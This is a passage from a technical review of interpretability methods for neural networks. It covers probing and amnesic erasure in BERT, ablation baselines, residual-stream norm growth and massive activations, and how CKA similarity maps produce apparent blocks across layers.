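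In an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, the probe recovered tense with 82.9 per cent accuracy after training on varied tense and 82.8 per cent after training on past tense only. Chance was 50 per cent. No word associated with a probing label appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising words.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full data, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random embeddings, the probe scored nearly the same whether the model had trained on varied tense (63.8 per cent) or past tense only (63.1 per cent).

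They also ran a test where they knew exactly what the task required. The encoder had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" at random places in half of the strings. A probe could detect "c" well above chance. Smaller encoders preserved less of this information, which was irrelevant to the task, suggesting that models keep such information when they have spare capacity.

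These encoders were recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, not transformers. The finding also carries over imperfectly to language models, because nearly every property of a text helps to predict some next word. However, a language model's state at a given token may contain much that is irrelevant to the prediction there, and a probe can't distinguish it from the relevant information.

### Erasing a property from BERT

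Amnesic probing tests use directly, by removing a property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed from every state the directions that the classifier used. For a single direction w of length one, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

They then trained a new classifier on the edited states, removed its directions too, and repeated these steps until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

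Removing any directions damages a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much harm, they concluded that they had no evidence the model used the information. In a further control, they gave the correct label back to the model as an extra vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing label could account for the damage.

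The table gives their results for BERT-base, whose states have 768 entries. Without erasure, the model predicted 94 per cent of words correctly, because in this experiment the input included the word itself.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
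| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no relation to importance (rank correlation about 0.09), though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate one. The clearest evidence of use is for the twelve parts of speech. Erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Erasing dependencies lowered accuracy to 7.1 per cent, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3 per cent. When BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy was 4.7 per cent whether dependencies or random directions were removed, which is no evidence of use by Elazar and colleagues'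 own rule.

Part of speech also mattered far more for some words than for others. After the erasure, BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent.

Elazar and colleagues then erased the twelve-tag part-of-speech property at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. With the words visible, probes could decode part of speech at over 80 per cent at every layer, but erasure did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, reducing the model's accuracy by 41 points. With the words hidden, erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes decoded part of speech accurately only towards the end. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech early in BERT by decoding it from visible words, whereas the damage from erasure places it near the top.

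*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as an assumption of this method that an erasure procedure can remove a property's information precisely. INLP removes only the information about a property that a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove information about correlated properties. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran amnesic probing on BERT with two other erasure methods in place of INLP.

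### Why erasing one direction is not enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing only the one direction a probe found doesn't establish whether the model needs the property, because the property is usually still there afterwards. Researchers often rely on this test, reading a large loss of accuracy as proof that the model needs the property and a small loss as proof that it doesn't.

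Jiang used three tasks in which the model has to update a running answer at every token. In parity, the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the permutation task, it is the combined result of successive reorderings of three objects. In the bracket task, it is how deeply the brackets are nested, up to ten levels. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model on each task with four random seeds: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). He also fine-tuned pretrained Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M and, for brackets only, Pythia-410M.

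After removing the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the edited states. For brackets, the new probe at the transformer's layer 0 scored 1.000, the same as the old one. For parity, the new probe at Mamba's layer 3 scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 for the old one. In 58 of the 60 runs of the small models, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value.

Jiang explains this with a state of two entries, h = (y, y), which holds the same yes-or-no answer twice. If the probe uses the first entry, removing it leaves (0, y), and a new probe recovers the answer perfectly from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model reads the first entry and stays the same if it reads the second. The answer is still available either way, so the change in accuracy measures only whether the model and the probe used the same copy.

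In the experiments on brackets, removing the direction reduced the models' accuracy by up to about a third, while new probes did as well as those used before the removal. On parity and permutations, the loss was at most 4.9 per cent according to the main text, though an appendix gives 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer on parity. This discrepancy leaves the size of the losses uncertain but doesn't affect the result from the new probes.

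Jiang then erased whole subspaces with INLP and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing random subspaces of the same size. The table gives each drop as a fraction of the model's original above-chance accuracy. Chance accuracy is 0.50 for parity, 0.17 for permutations and 0.09 for brackets.

| Task | Model | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Loss | Loss with random directions |
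|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 of 128 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

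On parity and permutations, the information therefore seemed unused only because too few directions were removed. The bracket results are harder to interpret, because removing even 100 random directions out of 128 is destructive. But removing only 32 directions gave the transformer a loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

The LSTM row shows the opposite gap between decoding and use. After the erasure, a new probe could still decode parity with 86 per cent accuracy, but the model had lost nearly all of its performance. The model could not use the remaining parity information in the format that the probe had learned to read.

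Jiang concludes that the readable states carry most of the task. On parity and permutations, however, the tested layer was nearly always the last of the four, followed only by a final normalisation and the output layer. The property he probed was also the answer the model had to give, so it had to be present in that state, and the result is weak evidence of where the model computes it.

One Mamba run is puzzling for the same reason. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 0.514 on parity, about chance, but the model performed as well as before. Little computation follows that layer, so it is hard to see how the model recovered the answer, unless the normalisation exposed information that a linear probe couldn't find.

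### The best layer for a probe and the most fragile layer

Jiang also reports that, in the fine-tuned models, the probe's accuracy peaks several layers after the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. For brackets in Pythia-160M, whose layers run from 0 to 11, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, while removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. The two layers were 23 and 19 in Mamba-130M, and 22 and 9 in Pythia-410M.

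This comparison is weaker than it looks because it relies on removing single directions, which Jiang had just rejected as a test of whether a model needs information. It therefore shows only where the model is sensitive to the particular copy of the information that the probe found. The damage also varied widely between seeds, at 30 ± 19 points in Pythia-160M and 21 ± 23 in Pythia-410M.

The location of a probe's peak is also unreliable when several layers score almost the same. In the small Mamba models, bracket accuracy reached 1.000 at more than one layer, so the nominal best layer was 2 for some seeds and 3 for others. Removing a direction reduced performance by 12 to 14 per cent at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3.

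Jiang's remedy is to take the shallowest layer where the probe scores within half a point of its maximum. This puts the readable layer in Pythia-160M between 6 and 10, depending on the seed, which includes the most fragile layer, 7. In Mamba-130M it falls between 20 and 23, just above the most fragile layer, 19. So in these two models, most of the gap between the readable layer and the most fragile layer comes from choosing the layer where the probe's score peaks.

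Probes and interventions must also act on the same vector. A common software option returns Pythia's last state after the final normalisation, whereas an ablation edits the state before it. A researcher who mixes the two compares different quantities at the end of the model, and many claims about late stages concern this part of the model.

### A count that the model has but doesn't give

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the right answer can be decoded but the output is wrong. They asked Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most of the models did little better than chance (33 per cent). Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, and Llama spread its answers almost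 evenly.

For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict that letter's count in a word from the word's last token, then tested it on words that were not in the training data. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate at most layers in all the models, including on words that the model miscounted. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens passed 90 per cent in the first layers, while probes on the last token of the prompt, where the model must answer, stayed below 80 per cent.

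The count can be decoded early at the word, but some of that information is missing where the answer forms. This loss would explain part of the failure without any suppression. However, probes at the end of the prompt still recovered far more information about the count than the models' answers showed, and Datta and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to late layers that override the right answer.

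Their main evidence is that the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one, measured with the logit lens, widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 points to the gap, the last layer's attention added 9, and its MLP added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, and the other late components added almost nothing.

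This gap can widen without any suppression. For example, before the last layer the lens might give "1" a probability of 6 per cent and the right answer, "2", 4 per cent. If the last layer then raises the probability of digits in general, "1" may end at 54 per cent and "2" at 36. The gap grows from 2 to 18 points, but "1" is still one and a half times as likely as "2", and the probability of the right answer has increased ninefold.

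Datta and colleagues also computed the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong. The wrong answer must end up ahead on these prompts, so a gap that starts near zero has to open at some layer. The difference between the two answers' logits would show whether the last layers push the model away from the right answer. They used such a difference in their patching experiments but not in the layer-by-layer analysis.

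The patching evidence is modest. Copying in one attention head's output from a clean prompt reduced Qwen2.5-3B's preference for the right answer by 10 to 15 per cent. The paper places this head in the final layer, which it gives as layer 32, but Lad and colleagues list 36 layers for this model. The paper also weights each score by its own size before averaging, so a few prompts with strong effects count for more than many with none. Early decodability is well supported, but the late suppression stage still needs to be tested by removing the supposed suppressors and checking whether the right answer emerges.

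### How an ablation can point to the wrong layer

Interventions can correct misleading probe results, but their own results depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the removed activation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, and resampled ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different, randomly chosen text.

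| What the layer writes | What later layers use | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on every text | A value near 10 | Damage | No change | No change |
| +1 or −1, equally often | Only its square | Damage | Damage | No change |
| +1 or −1, equally often | Its sign | Damage | Damage | Damage |

Only the last row's layer passes on information about the text that later layers use, and all three ablations detect it. The top row's layer supplies a constant, but zero ablation makes it look essential. The middle row's layer writes values that average 0 but are never 0, so zero and mean ablation both give later layers an input they never normally receive. The resulting damage shows how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs and is weak evidence of what the removed layer does.

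Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to keep their deletions consistent with their layer swaps. Their curve of damage against layer depth therefore includes the effect of losing whatever each layer adds regardless of the text, and mean ablation could give a differently shaped curve.

Erasing a direction raises the same problem, because it sets the state's value along that direction to zero even if the usual value is far from zero. Jiang compared his probe directions with random ones of similar variance. That comparison doesn't control for a large constant value, because a constant has no variance.

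Deleting a component can also do too little damage to show how much the model normally uses it, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Lad and colleagues cite this behaviour, called self-repair, as support for the iterative-inference view. Suppose a head in layer 5 adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a head in layer 9 adds 2 only when that contribution is missing. Deleting the layer-5 head lowers the logit by 1, and deleting the layer-9 head does nothing, but deleting both lowers it by 3. Deleting one layer at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters much. The middle layers' tolerance of deletion could come from self-repair as well as from layers that do little.

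In a similar experiment on BERT, Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at one layer, then trained probes on all the later layers to see how much had come back. With the words visible, erasure in the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 for the remaining layers. With the words hidden, BERT instead failed to recover from erasure in the early layers. After erasure at layer 2, later probes reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy, against 32 per cent for always guessing the most common tag.

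In both settings, the erasure damaged word prediction most where later layers recovered the least of the erased property. This was near the top when the words were visible and around layer 3 when they were hidden. Fewer layers remain to restore a property erased at a later layer, and none remain after the last, so damage can rise with depth even in a model that uses the property equally at every layer.

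## Does the growing size of activations create apparent stages?

Growing activations can create apparent stages because an update of a given size changes a long vector less than a short one. If every layer added something new of the same size, the measured change per layer would fall with depth, so late layers would seem only to refine what early layers had built. Activation growth can explain some published curves, such as rising MLP output, but not the change halfway through Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The "compression" stage in the scheme of mixing, compression and refinement is an extreme case, because most of it comes from the size of one token's vector.

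### Why the residual stream grows

The norm of a vector, written |h|, is its length. When a layer adds its output F_l to the stream, the new length follows from

|h_(l+1)|² = |h_l|² + 2 · |h_l| · |F_l| · cos φ + |F_l|²

where φ is the angle between the update and the stream. The stream grows even if the update is perpendicular to it (cos φ = 0). It stops growing only if cos φ is −|F_l| / (2|h_l|) or lower, meaning that the update points against the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that updates are unlikely to do this layer after layer in a space with many dimensions. Early in training, they add, updates tend to point along the stream, and its norm can then grow about linearly with the number of layers.

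Layer normalisation removes the residual stream's length before each part of a layer reads it. Two states with the same direction but different lengths therefore receive nearly the same update, which turns the shorter one more. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a stream of length 50 by 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 500 by only 0.6 degrees. A late layer could compensate by writing longer vectors, but it would need larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

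Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream rose by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold overall. This excludes the first token, which behaved differently. Many other models showed similar growth, but in some EleutherAI models the norm fell. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so the model seems to have learned at least part of the growth. The authors' best guess is that layer normalisation makes it hard to cancel old information exactly, so the model outweighs it by writing new features 4.5 per cent larger at each layer.

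### A model in which every layer does the same amount

A null model shows what growth alone does to a similarity curve. Suppose that the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Count the embedding as state 1, so that state i is the sum of i such vectors and has length √i. A later state j contains the same i vectors plus others perpendicular to them, so the dot product of the two states is i, and

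cos(state i, state j) = i / (√i · √j) = √(i/j)

| State | Norm | Size of next update relative to the state | Cosine with next state | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 35° |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 24° |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 10° |

The cosine similarity between neighbouring states rises with depth, even though every layer adds an equally large vector in a new direction. A researcher who treated a similarity of 0.95 as a sign of a settled representation would place a boundary at state 10, although the process has no boundaries.

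If each update is perpendicular to the current state, the cosine between an earlier state h_i and a later state h_j is |h_i| / |h_j|, whatever the size of the updates. If the norm grows by 4.5 per cent at every layer, as in GPT-2 XL, all neighbouring states have a cosine of 1/1.045, or 0.96, and the curve across layers is flat. The way the norm grows can therefore determine whether a model seems to settle. This null model is only a baseline, because the real updates in GPT-2 XL must point partly in the direction of the existing state. Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated updates of the observed size would produce far less growth than they measured in that model.

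Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured these cosines over 10 million tokens, mainly in Pythia models. Neighbouring layers were more similar in larger models, which they had expected because they thought each layer of a larger model would change the stream less. The null model predicts the same trend from depth alone. Its mean cosine, averaged over the states after each layer as in their measurements, is 0.88 for 6 layers and 0.95 for 24. Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average state at each layer to control for changes in norm. This removes an offset shared by all tokens, but the part that differs between tokens can still grow and dilute later updates.

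### The change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

The most detailed study of update sizes is *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), by Csordás, Manning and Potts. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random school-level maths problems from GSM8K. The stream's norm grew rapidly, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly. The size of each update relative to the stream, |F_l| / |h_l|, was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle (especially for attention), and rose again in the last few layers.

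The ratio already takes size into account, but growth can still lower it, as the third column of the table shows. Steady growth can't explain the pattern in Llama, though, where the ratio stays level and then drops. In the null model, the ratio falls fastest at the start and by only about 1 per cent per layer around state 40.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each update and the residual stream it is added to. This cosine doesn't depend on the length of either vector, so growth alone can't reverse its sign. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned sharply positive, at about the same depth as the drop in relative contribution. They interpret negative values as layers erasing features, positive values as layers strengthening them, and zero as layers writing new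 ones.

That interpretation is less certain than the sign change. If the stream is (10, 0) and the update is (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, although most of the update points in a new direction. Csordás and colleagues themselves warn that the cosine misses new features when a layer also erases or strengthens old ones.

The drop in relative contribution and the sign change in the cosine are not independent evidence either, because updates that point along the stream make it grow faster. Suppose the stream has norm 1 and each of the next ten layers writes an update of size 0.3. If the cosine is −0.2, the stream shrinks to 0.88 and the relative contribution rises to 0.34. If it is +0.2, the stream grows to 1.90 and the relative contribution falls to 0.16. The change of direction could therefore cause much of the drop, even if the updates stay the same size.

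### What happens when a layer is skipped

Csordás and colleagues also ran each prompt with one layer skipped and compared every later layer's update with its normal one. They recorded the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts, in case a layer mattered only rarely. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on the later layers than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's output about as much.

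One experiment tested whether layers prepare information for later tokens by skipping a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measuring the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Some decline is inevitable towards the end of a model, because no attention follows the last layer to carry its output to other tokens. But halfway through Llama, 40 layers remain that could carry information to other tokens.

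Dilution may explain part of these results. Removing a short update from a long residual stream barely changes the stream's direction, so later layers receive almost the same normalised input. But dilution can't explain everything, because the final normalisation dilutes the update too and the output still changed. The second-half layers seem to write small updates in directions that affect the unembedding's output. Consistent with this, the logit lens showed the prediction approaching its final form from about the same depth. The lens can show a prediction later than it forms, but the tests on later tokens don't depend on the lens.

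The halfway change in Llama 3.1 70B therefore remains after correcting for activation size. The cosine's change of sign is the clearest evidence, and the weak effect on later tokens supports it. Csordás and colleagues found similar patterns in the 8B and 405B versions, but the Qwen 3 models were less uniform. Relative contributions fell less in the 14B model, and in the 32B model the early layers contributed less than the late ones. The early layers of the 32B model also hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens. The model seemed to combine information from those tokens only from around layer 40, much of it in a single layer. These differences make it uncertain whether a halfway boundary applies to all transformers.

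### Larger MLP outputs and residual sharpening

Lad and colleagues base their last stage, residual sharpening, partly on the finding that MLP outputs are largest in the last few layers. When the residual stream grows from layer to layer, a late layer has to write a larger update to change the stream's direction as much as an early layer did. Heimersheim and Turner found that MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL grew at roughly the same rate as the stream, so their size would peak near the end even if every layer did the same kind of work.

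Relative contributions are a better test, and their rise in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B suggests that something changes there. But a larger update doesn't necessarily sharpen the prediction. The final normalisation removes the stream's length, so late layers can change the prediction only by changing the stream's direction, which can flatten the distribution as easily as sharpen it. The size of the updates therefore supports a distinct final phase in Llama, but doesn't justify calling it "sharpening". The counts of suppression neurons are separate evidence, because they depend on the direction of a neuron's output weights and not on the size of the stream.

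### One very large token

The growth described so far applies to ordinary tokens. In many models, the first token's vector grows far more, because a few of its entries, called massive activations, become hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction.

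Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, base their three stages on this event. Mixing covers the first 20 per cent of the depth at most, compression lasts until about 85 per cent, and refinement fills the rest. They measure compression with matrix-based entropy. For a text of T tokens, they stack the T states into a matrix X with one row per token and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which give the matrix's strength along its main directions. Then

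H = −Σ p_j log p_j, with p_j = σ_j² / Σ σ_k²

Entropy is low if one direction accounts for nearly all of the total and high if many directions share it.

A single huge row is enough to make it low. The largest σ² equals the largest value of |Xv|² over all directions v of length 1. Choose v to point along the first token's state, with squared norm M, and let R be the sum of the other tokens' squared norms. The first row contributes M to |Xv|², and the others contribute αR, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how closely they line up with the first. So

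σ_1² ≥ M + αR

and the leading direction's share of the total is at least (M + αR) / (M + R), which approaches 1 as M grows, whatever the other tokens do.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose states are all perpendicular and have norm 1. The first token's norm then jumps to 100 in one layer and stays there, while the other norms grow by 10 per cent per layer and the states remain perpendicular.

| Layers after the jump | Norm of first token | Norm of each other token | Entropy (bits) |
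|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1 | 1.0 | 6.64 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 100 | 3.1 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 100 | 9.8 | 4.25 |
| 36 | 100 | 30.9 | 6.45 |

The sudden compression and long recovery in the entropy curve come from the first token. Without it, the entropy is 6.63 bits in every row, so the other 99 tokens spread over as many directions at the end as at the start.

Real models behave similarly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 GSM8K examples and found that entropy fell and attention changed when the first token's norm jumped. Across models, changes in that norm and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In Pythia 410M, the jump came at layer 5 regardless of the text. They also report that the αR term stays small compared with M throughout the compression stage, so the low entropy reflects almost only the first token. At 40 to 60 per cent of the depth,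 the other tokens' norms start to rise and the entropy recovers. In Gemma 7B, all the norms start high and then shrink for every token except the first, but the entropy curve follows the same pattern as in the other models.

They tested whether the massive activation causes the low entropy in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output from the first token only. The token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They give these values in bits, but their plots show normalised entropy, so the values may be fractions of the maximum. The result establishes that the massive activation does cause the low entropy, but it doesn't show that the model compresses what it knows about the text, which is what the name of the stage suggests.

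### The part of the compression stage that isn't about size

The first token's growth coincides with a real change in attention. In the middle layers, many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. The vectors that these heads copy from it are close to zero, so attending to it has almost no effect. In Llama 3 8B, removing the MLP output reduced the share of heads that treated the first token as a sink from between 0.85 and 1 to zero.

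Normalisation helps to explain the link. If a few entries in a vector are much larger than the rest, dividing by the vector's overall size gives almost the same result on every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes such near-constant states as implicit parameters, which heads can use as a fixed target. However, it found that a different normalisation could suppress massive activations and leave the sinks in place. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention models in which sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered. Mixing between tokens can therefore stay low when entropy does not, so a single stage shouldn't be defined by both.

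The scheme also has no boundary at the depth where the models' behaviour changes most clearly. On multiple-choice questions, logit-lens accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until about 40 to 60 per cent of the depth and then rose sharply, well inside the compression stage. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues considered adding a phase there but didn't, because massive activations neither appear nor disappear at that point. The halfway change in Llama 3.1 70B comes at a similar depth.

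### Looped models and norm-agnostic networks

Models that control the norm of the residual stream offer another test, because stages that depend on activation size should weaken or disappear in them. One example is Huginn-0125, a looped model that normalises the stream at every layer. Blayney and colleagues found that its mixing stages don't resemble those of any ordinary model they compared it with, and they attribute this to the normalisation, which suppresses massive activations. They suspect the same cause explains why the looped models they studied don't compress consistently, though probe accuracy in those models still peaks at mid-depth.

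Blayney and colleagues also found a plateau that came from size alone. They built 12-layer looped models with random weights and measured the cosine between the stream and the state it was approaching. One version normalised only the input to each part of a layer and did not feed the original text back in at every loop. Its cosine was high even though the stream had not converged, because the stream's norm grew without limit and dwarfed whatever the layers added. They call this an "illusion of convergence". Because the models were untrained, the plateau could not reflect learned stages.

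Figliolia and Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, designed a network in which the stream's norm has no effect on how far a layer can turn it. The network stores the stream's direction and norm separately. Each layer removes the part of its update that points along the stream, rescales the rest, and uses it to turn the direction by a learned amount. The cosine between stream and update is therefore zero by design, so the sign change seen in Llama could not appear in this network, whatever its layers were doing.

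Figliolia and Millidge trained ordinary and norm-agnostic networks with 18, 22, 28, 34 and 40 layers and the same number of parameters, then added up the angles through which the layers turned each token's state. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth in the norm-agnostic networks but levelled off in the ordinary ones. They take this as a sign that later layers in ordinary networks contribute less and less. Because the comparison is between whole networks of different depths, it doesn't show how the turning is distributed over the layers of any one network.

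The null model predicts a similar levelling off. Its angles add up to about 380 degrees over 18 layers and 610 over 40, so 2.2 times as many layers produce only 1.6 times as much turning, although every layer writes the same amount. The levelling off in ordinary networks could therefore come from the growing norm, even if the late layers have no different function. The norm-agnostic networks also reached a lower training loss at every depth, by a margin that grew with depth, which suggests that dilution had left some of the deeper layers' capacity unused. The company that designed these networks also ran the test, and the models were fairly small.

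One late change remained after correction for size. Figliolia and Millidge rescaled every state to the same length, so that no token could dominate, and measured how many directions the states varied along. This number rose markedly in the later layers of the ordinary networks but stayed fairly stable in the norm-agnostic ones. The late rise therefore isn't just the other tokens catching up with the first in size. Figliolia and Millidge suspect that it comes from updates that turn some tokens too far and others too little, because a layer can't detect the length of the stream it is adding to.

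## Why do maps of layer similarity show blocks?

Maps of layer similarity show blocks largely because a single direction in the activations can dominate the similarity score. When adjacent layers share that direction, they score close to 1 with one another even if they differ in most other ways. In image networks, the direction can come from a few images, and leaving them out makes the block disappear. In transformers, outlier tokens and outlier entries can have the same effect, and layers are also more similar because the residual stream accumulates their outputs.

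### How CKA compares two layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way. Take n tokens, stack their states at one layer into a matrix X with one row per token, and do the same at another layer to get Y. After subtracting the mean of each column, K_X = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens at the first layer, and K_Y = YYᵀ contains them at the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables of dot products:

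CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ / (|K_X| · |K_Y|)

Here ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and |K| is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from a rotation and a uniform change of scale. In the two-token model, where the state turned by 9 degrees per layer, every pair of layers would score 1, although the logit lens showed a jump halfway.

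Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use an equivalent formula based on principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance in a set of states:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√(Σ λ_i²) · √(Σ μ_j²))

λ_i is the variance of component i at the first layer, and u_i is a vector of length 1 that gives each token's position along it. μ_j and v_j are the same quantities at the second layer. Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of its variances, so a component that both layers share counts by the square of its variance.

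Suppose two layers share one component of variance 10, and each also has 20 components of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. Only a third of each layer's variance is shared. The numerator is 10 × 10 = 100, and each square root in the denominator is √(10² + 20 × 1²) = √120, so CKA is 100/120 = 0.83. The table varies the size of the shared component.

| Variance of the shared component | Share of each layer's variance | CKA |
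|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.95 |
| 40 | 67% | 0.99 |

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA with a related measure, normalized Bures similarity, which depends on a component's variance linearly instead of quadratically. Bures similarity would give the two layers in the example a score of 0.33, equal to the share of variance they have in common.

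### Reading the map

Researchers compute CKA for every pair of layers and plot the results as a heatmap, with the layers in order along both axes. The diagonal is always 1. If the states change steadily with depth, similarity falls with distance from the diagonal and the map shows a ridge. A block is a bright square on the diagonal, which appears when several adjacent layers all resemble one another.

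In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) found both patterns in the same image transformer, DeiT-S, using a similar map based on cosines. When they trained the model on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, its higher layers formed a plateau, but when they trained it on the much larger ImageNet, the map showed a ridge throughout. A block can therefore depend on the training data as well as the architecture.

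The edges of blocks are easy to interpret as boundaries between stages. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, measures the distance between adjacent rows of the CKA map and treats large peaks as "compartment boundaries".

A single component can create the edge of a block. Suppose a component of variance 10 appears at layer 5 and remains until the end, while every layer replaces all 20 smaller components, each of variance 1. The map is dark up to layer 4 and then shows a uniform square with a similarity of 0.83. This looks like a sharp boundary followed by one long stage, although two thirds of the variance is new at every layer.

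The same component can also hide an edge. If the 20 small components stay fixed for many layers and then all change at once, similarity across that layer drops only from 1 to 0.83. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, this abrupt change would look like a faint line inside a block.

### A few pictures behind the blocks in image networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets, image networks with residual connections, at various depths and widths. As the networks got deeper or wider, a large block appeared in the later part of their CKA maps. Networks without residual connections showed it too, so the block can't come only from layers adding to their input. The block depended on the network's size relative to its training data, since narrower networks also developed blocks when trained on fewer images.

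The layers inside the block shared a first principal component, which accounted for most of the variance. Removing it from the states almost eliminated the block. Networks that differed only in their random seed all had a block, but its size and position varied, and the states inside it differed greatly between networks.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of test images. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in an otherwise identical network trained from another seed. Plain blue images activated the first network's middle layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white ones had much less effect.

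They then recomputed the maps without the most dominant 10 per cent of images, and the block disappeared in all three ResNet-164 networks they examined. In one of the three, removing the top 1 per cent was enough. Training networks with a penalty on the first component also removed the block, without harming performance on new images. The block is a real property of these networks, but it mostly reflects how strongly they respond to background colour.

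### Outlier entries in transformers

Transformers often have a few entries of the residual stream that vary far more than the rest, which researchers call outlier or rogue dimensions. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison of layers by Belrose and colleagues, whose similarity score is the cosine between two covariance matrices, A and B:

⟨A, B⟩ / (|A| · |B|)

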